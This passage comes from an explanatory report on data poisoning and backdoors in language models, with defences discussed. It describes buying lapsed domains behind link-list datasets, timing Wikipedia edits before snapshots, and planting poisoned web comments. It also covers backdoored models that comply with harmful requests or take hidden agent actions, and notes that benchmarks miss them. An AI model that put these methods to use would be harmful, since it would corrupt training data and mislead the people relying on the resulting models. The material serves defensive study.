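The share of poisoned examples mattered in a different fine-tuning study, *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where the poison made a model mention a chosen subject more often. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. The model did this without a rare trigger, so the clean examples may have counteracted the poison by showing the model ordinary answers.

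The effect of false facts probably also depends on their share of the training data, though the evidence is less direct. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained models on true and false statements about the same 52 subjects. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Because the total amount of training stayed the same, the number of false statements rose with their share, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

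Whether more clean data helps the accounting firm depends on what the poisoned data does. If forty forum posts say that businesses must keep tax records for two years, four thousand posts with the correct period may well outweigh them, but four thousand posts about printer settings probably won't. Clean posts are also unlikely to remove a backdoor, however many there are, if none of them contains its trigger.

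### False medical information and unchanged test scores

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested false facts at a much lower share of the training data. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital where the team works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8% when the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The false text came from 2,000 articles.

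The effect is modest, but it came from a tiny part of the data and needed no trigger, so it could reach any patient who asks about vaccines. The result is consistent with the idea that the effect of false facts depends on their share of the data, because the relevant share is presumably that among texts about vaccines, which would have been far higher than 0.001%.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A hospital that compared models by these scores would have had no reason to avoid a poisoned one.

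The team did better by checking the answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Flagging medical claims that the graph did not support caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review gives the method an F1 score of 85.7%, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Together, the two figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

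Checking a model's answers against a reliable reference source can catch errors of any origin, including honest mistakes in the training data, but only in fields where the facts are settled and recorded. For example, an accounting firm could check answers about filing deadlines against official tax rules, but it could not look up whether a rival's payroll tool is more reliable than its own.

### Why benchmarks miss poison

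A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that will rarely include a backdoor's trigger. When Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks, it scored within about one percentage point of the clean version on each.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples with and without 100 poisoned ones. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each benchmark.

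| Benchmark | Original model | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 95 | 50 | 75 |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84 | 41 | 54 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76 | 58 | 69 |

Of the two fine-tuned models, the one with the backdoor scored higher, so anyone choosing by score would have picked it. Poisoning does not itself make a model more capable. The researchers suspect that the poisoned dataset was more varied, and that some of the lost marks came from models explaining an answer when the test required a letter.

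A drop in a model's test score is also poor evidence of poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points. An identical model trained on true statements lost almost as much, so most of the loss came from the extra training itself. The difference of 0.31 points between the two models was small enough to be chance.

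Asking the model directly about a doubtful fact is better, but Tian and Rizoiu show that this can fail too. They built a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. In one set of runs, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests after being trained on a false one. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one. In those cases, the training had weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it, which showed only when the model had to use the fact.

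Their second experiment is closer to real use. They trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When the researchers asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, 15 of 36 answers asserted that police had made arson arrests. Only 3 of 36 did so after training on corrected posts, and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Some answers repeated the story without the false number, so a tester who searched for "183" would have missed them.

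The accounting firm should therefore test its assistant on the work the assistant will do. Besides asking how long businesses must keep tax records, a tester could ask it to write a client a plan for clearing out old files, and check whether following the plan would destroy any records too early.

### Filtering before training

Filters look for poisoned examples before the model learns from them, and their success depends heavily on the attack. *RPP* (2026) compares filters on backdoor attacks developed for image classifiers. One filter, which groups examples by the activity they produce inside a network, caught 97.8% of the poison from one attack and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the clean images. Against another attack, it caught only 9.3% of the poison and wrongly flagged 26.7% of the clean images. A different filter caught 92.1% of the poison from that second attack but only 52.9% from a third.

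Suppose these rates applied to an archive of 200,000 tickets that includes 250 poisoned ones. In the good case, the filter would throw out about 5,600 good tickets, which the firm could probably do without, and leave about five poisoned ones, too few for any of the backdoors in these experiments. In the bad case, it would throw out about 53,000 good tickets and leave 227 poisoned ones, more than enough for the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

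A filter only has to bring the number of poisoned examples below the threshold for implanting a backdoor. The firm doesn't know that threshold or which attack it faces. Using several different kinds of filter would help against some attacks, but *Phantom Transfer* found poison that data filters did not reliably remove.

### Robust training

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, describes defences that change the training itself, either by selecting the examples that seem most reliable or by reducing the influence of poison while the model learns. The defence with a mathematical guarantee takes a vote among many separately trained models, but it is too expensive for large language models.

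The fine-tuning results suggest that a lower learning rate would also make an attack harder, because the attacker would need more poisoned examples. However, the model would also learn more slowly from good examples. An increase from 20 poisoned examples to 90 would matter if the attacker were a contractor who could slip in only a few dozen, but much less on a public forum where anybody can post.

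### Inspecting the finished model

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it can only inspect the model. The largest research effort on such inspection was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor.

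Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. In large, complex models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

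Neither method is a general test for backdoors. Detectors that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to adapt them extensively. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

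The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and somebody could exploit that just like a planted trigger. An alarm from a detector therefore indicates a fault, but not necessarily poison. The programme's methods for removing a detected backdoor reduced the threat, but some of the weakness may remain, and removing it completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Retraining without the poison is safer if the owner has the training data and can afford another run.

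Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with the hidden actions in their own agents. They tested four checks:

- **Monitoring actions.** A program examined each action before the agent carried it out, and in doubtful cases a second model judged whether the user's request justified it. This caught every harmful action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.
- **Probing at random.** The testers made the model's output more random and watched for harmful actions that appeared without the trigger. This also detected the backdoor, but needs a copy of the model.
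- **Comparing parameters.** They trained a clean model in the same way and compared its parameters with the suspect's. This worked too, but few users know how a downloaded model was trained.
- **Alignment benchmarks.** Comparing scores on standard tests did not separate the poisoned models from the clean ones.

Monitoring looks the most practical, because anyone who runs an agent can do it without seeing the model or its data. The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, since the test repeated the same harmful action in different conversations. Monitoring also won't help with a false answer about payroll tax, which involves no action. It would work well against the refund backdoor, because a program outside the model could check every refund against the firm's rules, and the trigger would then achieve nothing.

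### How records and tests support each other

Suppose that 1% of models like the firm's contain a backdoor, and that 95% of clean models and 94% of poisoned ones pass a benchmark. A model that passes still has a 0.99% chance of containing a backdoor, so the firm has learned almost nothing about its data. Now suppose the firm had a test that caught 90% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 5% of clean models. A pass would lower the chance to about 0.1%, while an alarm would raise it only to about 15%, because clean models are far more common than poisoned ones.

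Even a test that good, which TrojAI did not find for large language models, would not explain what caused an alarm. Provenance records can help with that. If the assistant approves a refund because of one odd string, an engineer can search the training data for that string. Suppose it appears in sixty pages, and the records show that they all came from one forum in the same week. The firm can remove that week's pages, check everything else it took from the forum, retrain, and repeat the test. If the string is nowhere in the firm's data, the fault may lie in the base model, or the model may have learned a shortcut by itself.

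Testers can also use the records to decide what to test. If most of the assistant's information about payroll tools comes from a site where anyone can post without an account, testers should focus on payroll tools. The records alone wouldn't reveal a false post, because its origin would be recorded in the same way as an honest post's.

An auditor who checks the firm's data quality under ISO 42001 should therefore not accept benchmark scores as evidence that the data is clean. The auditor would learn more from seeing which sources the firm considered risky, what it tested as a result, and whether it could trace a bad answer back to the examples behind it. The firm has no records of its own for the base model, so it has to rely on tests and whatever the maker discloses.

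## Open datasets and model hubs: measured weaknesses and supply-chain checks

In most of these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider with little money could get poisoned examples into public datasets that developers download. They studied ten image datasets and the published copies of Wikipedia, and found all of them vulnerable.

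### Buying the websites behind a dataset

A link-list dataset contains web addresses, usually with a caption or label for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Publishers release only the links partly because the pictures take up so much storage. Those listed in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links, would take up several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are further reasons.

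In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed web address serves after the curator has looked at it, so users may see different content from what the curator saw. The attacker can do this without a break-in by buying a domain name that lapsed when its owner stopped paying for it. The attacker can't change the captions this way, because they are in the published list.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups returned no record of it, and an expired domain as buyable if a company that sells domain names was offering it. They left out domains that speculators were holding for resale. Then they ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table gives six of their results.

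| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. When COYO-700M was released during the study, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

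Carlini and colleagues found that, at July 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, this is about 40,000 images. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, and it misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. However, a working attack might cost more than $60, because they needed images with suitable captions and allowed a budget of $1,000 for the domains.

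This attack affects only people who download the dataset after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each one, answered every request with an error message, and watched the traffic. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. They still recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

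They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC3M they found one domain whose owner and pictures had both changed, but the new owner showed only adverts. They found nothing malicious in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M. These checks date from 2022, so they can't rule out a later attack, and the shares and prices will have changed since.

### Hash checks on link lists

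Curators can guard against this weakness by publishing a hash of each picture with its link. The user's download program then checks each picture against its hash and discards any that don't match.

The maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers also added an option for checking hashes to img2dataset, the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they saw. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper had no hashes.

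A published hash also helps only if a program compares it with the downloaded file. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had hashes when the study began. The researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The PubFig script required the user to run the check separately. A firm that downloads a dataset distributed as a list of links should therefore confirm that the check is switched on and record how many files fail.

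Many files will fail a hash check. CC3M had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had presumably only resized or re-encoded most of the other 1.8 million. A user who required matching hashes would have kept a third of the original dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same objection about LAION.

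The NSA wants curators to download their listed data again from time to time, then remove anything that has changed or flag it for review. Reviewing the changes by hand looks unrealistic for the biggest datasets. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again five months after its release, about 175 million images had changed. A person checking one image a second, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 24 years to review them all.

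A perceptual hash tolerates more change, staying nearly the same when somebody resizes a picture. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original, so the method is a poor defence against deliberate attacks, though it is good at catching accidental changes.

Hashes also can't reveal that a picture was already bad when the curator computed them, which matters for datasets that added hashes years after collection. Some pictures are bad when first uploaded. For example, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, artists protested by uploading pictures containing the words "NoAI" to the site ArtStation to taint the training data of future models.

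Later studies confirm that listed links keep going dead, though they didn't measure how many domains were for sale. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found that about 10% of the LAION-5B links it tried no longer worked. *Theia* (2026) describes a download of 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, another dataset that consists only of links and labels. Its program rejected incomplete files and error pages disguised as pictures, and replaced each dead link with one of the 1.7 million others on the list. These checks catch broken files, but a complete picture from a domain's new owner could pass them.

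The most thorough solution is for the maintainers to store the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this for about 12 million images, which is possible because they are thought to be in the public domain. The maintainers pay for storage and downloads, but everyone gets the same files. LAION-5B's curators could hardly do the same, since their list includes millions of copyrighted images.

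### Bad edits before a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids programs from scraping its live pages and instead publishes snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia taken at a particular time. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot is taken, so the snapshot keeps the edit even after volunteers revert it on the live page.

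Without editing any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated how often this would work. Twice a month, a program took a snapshot of the English Wikipedia, copying the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. From earlier snapshots, the researchers could predict to within about an hour when the program would copy a given article. They also examined 18 months of edits and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

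An attacker's edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer reverts it before the copy is made. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the program could have copied the article and was still there at the latest possible time. By this cautious measure, 6.5% of edits would have got into the snapshot.

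The NSA says an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, but the figure is easier to interpret as the average chance that a malicious edit gets through. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia's edit limits and blocks on suspicious users would probably stop the attacker first. But an attacker could choose articles that few people watch, or repeat an edit after a volunteer reverts it.

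Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Developers of multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia for those languages, because less other text is available.

### Random order or a delay for snapshots

Hashes wouldn't help with snapshots, since the bad edit is already in the official copy. A defence would be to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't tell when the program would reach a given article and would have to keep the edit in place all day. With an average review time of 2.5 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles.

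Alternatively, Wikipedia could take the snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made during that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. This looks like the better choice, because it also catches ordinary vandalism and makes the snapshot, which many developers will use for months, only a day older.

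Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025 the NSA and other agencies were still advising collectors such as Wikipedia to adopt one of these defences, and described the snapshot times as known. That suggests little had changed, although the agencies took much of their information from the 2023 study. They also advise developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

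Verification takes time, and reference data goes out of date. If the accounting firm kept using a verified snapshot from January, its assistant would give last year's thresholds after a tax change in April. The firm could use the older snapshot for general knowledge and take current tax rules directly from the tax authority.

Neither defence stops an edit that moderators accept. *Small edits, large models* (2026) studied edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that improves coverage of animal welfare. The edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and passed normal review, yet still influenced language models. It would be odd to call accurate edits poison, but a less scrupulous group could probably use the same patience to favour a company's products, and no delay would help if reviewers accepted the edits.

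### What cards, bills of materials and signatures record

Hubs also carry records that are meant to help users judge what they download.

| Record | Contents | Who produces it | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset or model card | A written description, such as sources, purpose and known limitations | The publisher | Anything the publisher doesn't know or leaves out |
| AIBOM | A machine-readable list of datasets, licences and components | Often a program that copies from the card | Whether the listed data was sound |
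| Signature | Hashes of the released files, approved with a private key | Whoever released that version | Whether the signer was honest or the data clean |

Good documentation can record a weakness without fixing it. *LAION-5B* (2022) answers a standard question about whether the dataset relies on outside resources, and whether these will stay constant, by disclosing that it relies on links to the web. A careful user could have foreseen split-view poisoning from that answer, but could not check the pictures until the hashes were released.

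### How complete AIBOMs are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran a free OWASP tool on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a widely used public hub, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool builds an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from a model's card and other public information, then scores it out of 100.

The mean score was 54, and the best model scored only 69. The fields that identify a model were nearly always filled in, but only 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of those descriptions were more than placeholder text. The score can therefore make a model look better documented than it is, because some of the points come from technical fields that the tool always fills in.

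The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and for information about training were empty in all 97,940 AIBOMs. Presumably at least some publishers had described what their models were for, so the tool probably failed to find or convert the information. The 39% figure for datasets is more informative because the rate differs between groups of models. For example, 65% of models that cited a research paper named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others.

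A dataset's name is also a weak record of the training data when the dataset is only a list of links. Two developers can truthfully report using LAION-400M after downloading different pictures from the same addresses. A useful entry would give the download date and a hash of the files the developer used. Erfan and colleagues mention a research tool, AIBoMGen, that creates a signed AIBOM, including such hashes, while the model is training. This seems much more reliable than reconstructing the AIBOM from a web page afterwards, but only the developer can do it.

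*Learning From the Best* (2026) compared 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that popular models tended to have longer model cards, with more code examples and links. A long card may still not describe the training data, so the accounting firm should check whether it does.

Large developers also leave gaps in their documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers. Models from companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 45% on training and data. The rest averaged 51%, probably because they included more open models, whose makers have to document more. Even so, a buyer can't treat a signature on the code as evidence that a company discloses its data.

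These audits covered models, and the cards of datasets may be better or worse.

### Few signatures, and often on the wrong file

*Sentry* (2025) describes how publishers can sign datasets and models with Sigstore, a system that software developers also use. Each signature comes with a key or certificate, and a public log helps users confirm who signed.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that only about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes users uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023 were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face declined to share the keys. On Maven Central, a hub for Java software that requires signing, 97% of files had a signature and 73% of the signatures were valid.

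These figures are three years old and signing may have become more common since, but the contrast between the two hubs is still useful. A rule from the hub seems to work far better than warnings to publishers. Even the SolarWinds attack of 2020, one of the largest software supply-chain attacks ever, had no noticeable effect on how many people signed.

A valid signature may cover only part of a release. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign a model's parameters but not its templates and configuration files, which also affect how it behaves. Signing all of these components and checking them each time the model runs would have prevented the attack in that study.

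Users also often run a different file from the one the developer signed. Suppose the accounting firm wants to run its base model on an ordinary server. The full version is too big, so an engineer downloads a quantised copy, which somebody else has compressed by storing the parameters less precisely. The developer's signature doesn't cover this copy. The person who compressed it can sign it, but they could just as easily sign a copy they had backdoored.

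In theory, the firm could compress the signed original in the same way and compare hashes. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of the software packages in Debian, a free operating system, and get identical files.

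This gap would be fairly easy to close. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the compressed files in four collections that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in the main 4-bit format. After adding two missing settings, they exactly reproduced seven of the eight files they tested on a common type of processor. If publishers recorded those settings, users could detect tampering that occurred during compression. They still couldn't detect poison in the original model, because faithful compression would carry it over.

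### Who answers for volunteer-run data

The supplier controls in ISO 27001 are of little use for open datasets, which often come without a contract and sometimes have hardly any organisation behind them. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), LAION's datasets have greatly influenced the development of image generators.

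LAION can't control how people use its lists. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of the similar dataset CommonPool, cites the wide impact of models trained on LAION-5B as evidence that developers may use public data regardless of the curator's intent. A warning in the documentation therefore protects only users who follow it.

LAION has faced lawsuits over the copyrighted images in its lists, so giving data away doesn't remove every legal risk. But if a free dataset poisoned the accounting firm's assistant, the firm would have no contract to enforce, and a small non-profit might be unable to pay for the damage anyway.

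In practice, the firm has to answer for the data it uses. The NSA holds organisations responsible for keeping bad material out of the web-crawled datasets they use, and advises those that lack the resources to do this not to use such datasets. The same principle makes sense for a volunteer's dataset. The firm can name an employee as the owner of its copy. That person can decide which version to use, run the hash checks, read a sample, and watch for corrections from the publisher.

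It is inefficient for thousands of firms to check the same dataset separately. The hub could do some of this work once for everybody, for example by refusing datasets distributed as lists of links without hashes. Maven Central's experience suggests that most publishers would comply.

### Does openness make data safer?

Defenders of open data argue that mistakes and attacks are more likely to be found when anyone can inspect the data. For example, Carlini and colleagues could count the expired domains only because the lists were public, and their warning led the maintainers of six datasets to publish hashes.

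After LAION-5B was found to contain links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford Internet Observatory to clean it up. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), they compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses, and removed 2,236 links. That is about one link in 2.6 million, too rare to find by reading a random sample.

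The clean-up of LAION-5B worked because expert organisations already had a list of what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of poisoned images, and a newly created poisoned image would not be on such a list anyway. The clean-up was also slow. The dataset came out in 2022, and the corrected version followed in August 2024. Developers who had already downloaded the old version kept their copies unless they heard about the problem and acted.

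Openness also helps attackers, who can read the same list to see which domains are worth buying. That isn't a strong argument for secrecy, because a secret dataset can contain the same expired domains with nobody to notice them. Many developers have nevertheless become cautious about revealing their training data. On this evidence, public inspection is good at finding weaknesses that a program can test for, such as an expired domain or a known illegal image, but offers much less protection against a few hundred well-disguised poisoned examples.

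### Inherited training data

A dataset can inherit problems from a larger one. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the biggest link lists in full and more often use smaller selections. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. A firm might choose it because it is small and carefully selected, without realising that it depends on the same web addresses as the larger dataset.

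The accounting firm's assistant inherits problems from its base model in the same way. Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models that AI development depends on.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced the reuse of 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. The flag doesn't mean that anyone had poisoned their training data. Only 136 of the models had fine-tuned descendants on the hub, 419 in all, but 3,757 appeared in other people's code and 657 in web applications on Hugging Face. Checking only for fine-tuned descendants on the hub would therefore miss most of the places where a vulnerable model is reused.

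The NSA advises organisations to track the training data of the earlier models that each model was built on. The longer this chain, the less likely it is that every model in it has a complete record. If a base model and its fine-tuned version each had a 39% chance of having a dataset named, and the two were independent, both would have one named only about 15% of the time. The real figure may be higher, since people who build on a well-documented model may document their own work better.

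Suppose researchers announce that somebody poisoned a dataset last June, and the base model's AIBOM lists that dataset. The accounting firm can't retrain the base model without the bad data, so it would probably have to switch to another model. It should therefore keep its fine-tuning data and tests in a form that works with a different base model.

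## Scraped web pages: how much outside text reaches the training set

The accounting firm's scraped pages lack the modest safeguards of a public dataset. A dataset's publisher can release hashes and corrections, and Wikipedia's volunteers revert bad edits, but nobody does this for the web as a whole. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reports 2.16 billion pages from 36 million registered domains in a single crawl by Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers use as raw material for pre-training. That is too many domains for a developer to sign a supplier agreement with each site owner.

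Hashes don't help much either, since no trusted person approved an earlier version of a forum page to compare it with. Differences from last month's copy are little evidence of tampering, because legitimate pages change too, sometimes completely. The NSA acknowledges these problems in its 2025 guidance and advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". It also describes filtering by the makers of base models as "a best-effort endeavor", for which it can't yet prescribe precise methods.

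Whether that advice is too cautious depends on how much text from strangers actually gets into a training set.

### Following a comment through the pipeline

The most direct estimate comes from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in July 2026. They studied public comments, because a comment section lets outsiders put text on a page they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

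P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text and removes menus and other clutter. Filters then discard whole pages that look like poor training material.

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran these copies through the extraction program and filters used for Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. The table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

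| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The whole calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13%.

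Few of these losses seem to come from detecting poison. The English-language filter, for example, mostly removes pages in other languages. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference from 5.5% significant. They also had a language model reword poisoned comments over several rounds to suit the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. Whether a comment survives apparently depends mostly on the rest of the page, which makes sense because the filters score whole pages and a comment is a few dozen words.

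The rates would differ in another pipeline. *AICC* (2025) describes a test in which researchers applied identical filters to the output of two extraction programs and were left with 372 billion tokens from one and 317 billion from the other.

### The effort behind 250 poisoned pages

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. To reach that number, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages (250 ÷ 0.00134). The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, on 3.4% of those pages, because most pages have no comments. Graf and colleagues consider this well within the reach of automated commenting.

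They don't deduct anything for pages that require a login. In a separate count, they found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If only 23% of the 3.4% accepted such posts, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same 6,300 comments. That deduction may be too large. The separate count covered 100 of the crawl's 100,000 files, which should hold about 2.2 million pages, so roughly 17% of pages had comment systems, rather than 3.4%. The count probably included pages that had comment software but no comments yet. If so, nearly 4% of all pages have a form open to anybody, and the original estimate needs no deduction. An attacker can also register accounts where they are required.

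Moderation is a bigger gap in the estimate. The researchers looked for comments in the saved code of each page, which doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or an editor who approves posts. They acknowledge that this may make their estimate too high. If sites blocked or deleted nine in ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would need to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. Nobody seems to have measured the real removal rate, and it surely differs between a newspaper and an abandoned blog.

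The researchers simulated all the insertions, because testing on live sites could have harmed the sites' owners and users. They confirmed that posting works on their private copies of WordPress, by far the most common comment platform in their sample, but they used its default settings. Their formula has no term for whether the crawler returns to a page after the comment appears.

To reach 0.13% of Common Crawl, somebody would have to comment on every page that has comments, about 73 million in one crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that this share is larger than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents, but the comparison overstates the danger. The 6,300 comments are worrying too, and are a better guide to the risk.

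### Adverts, rewriting and later training

Automated adverts are unlikely to carry poisoned text into a training set. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text adverts. Almost all the slots were empty placeholders that only a browser would fill. When they reloaded 10,000 pages with a program that behaves like a browser, most adverts appeared in separate frames whose contents the text extractor couldn't read. Developers can therefore worry less about these adverts than about comments. The finding doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which site owners publish as ordinary text.

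To test how surviving comments affect a model, the researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to follow requests, the largest model preferred the favoured company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model kept more of the bias, at 63.9% compared with 56.5%.

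There is only weak evidence that larger models always lose more of the effects of poisoned data in later training. The largest model tested here is much smaller than commercial models, and before instruction tuning the larger models had learned more from the lowest dose of poisoned data than the smaller ones.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose, 0.001%, was some 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of this length rather than 250. At the survival rates in the table, an attacker would have to post about a quarter of a million comments to get that many into the data. The figure of 250 also comes from whole poisoned documents, and a comment is a small part of a page. Planting a preference through comments therefore looks considerably harder than the figure of 6,300 posts suggests.

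Some developers have a language model rewrite scraped pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how much poison survives this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Type of poison | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeating the user's instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for answering harmful requests | 6.7% |
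| False claim that one company is better | 65.3% |

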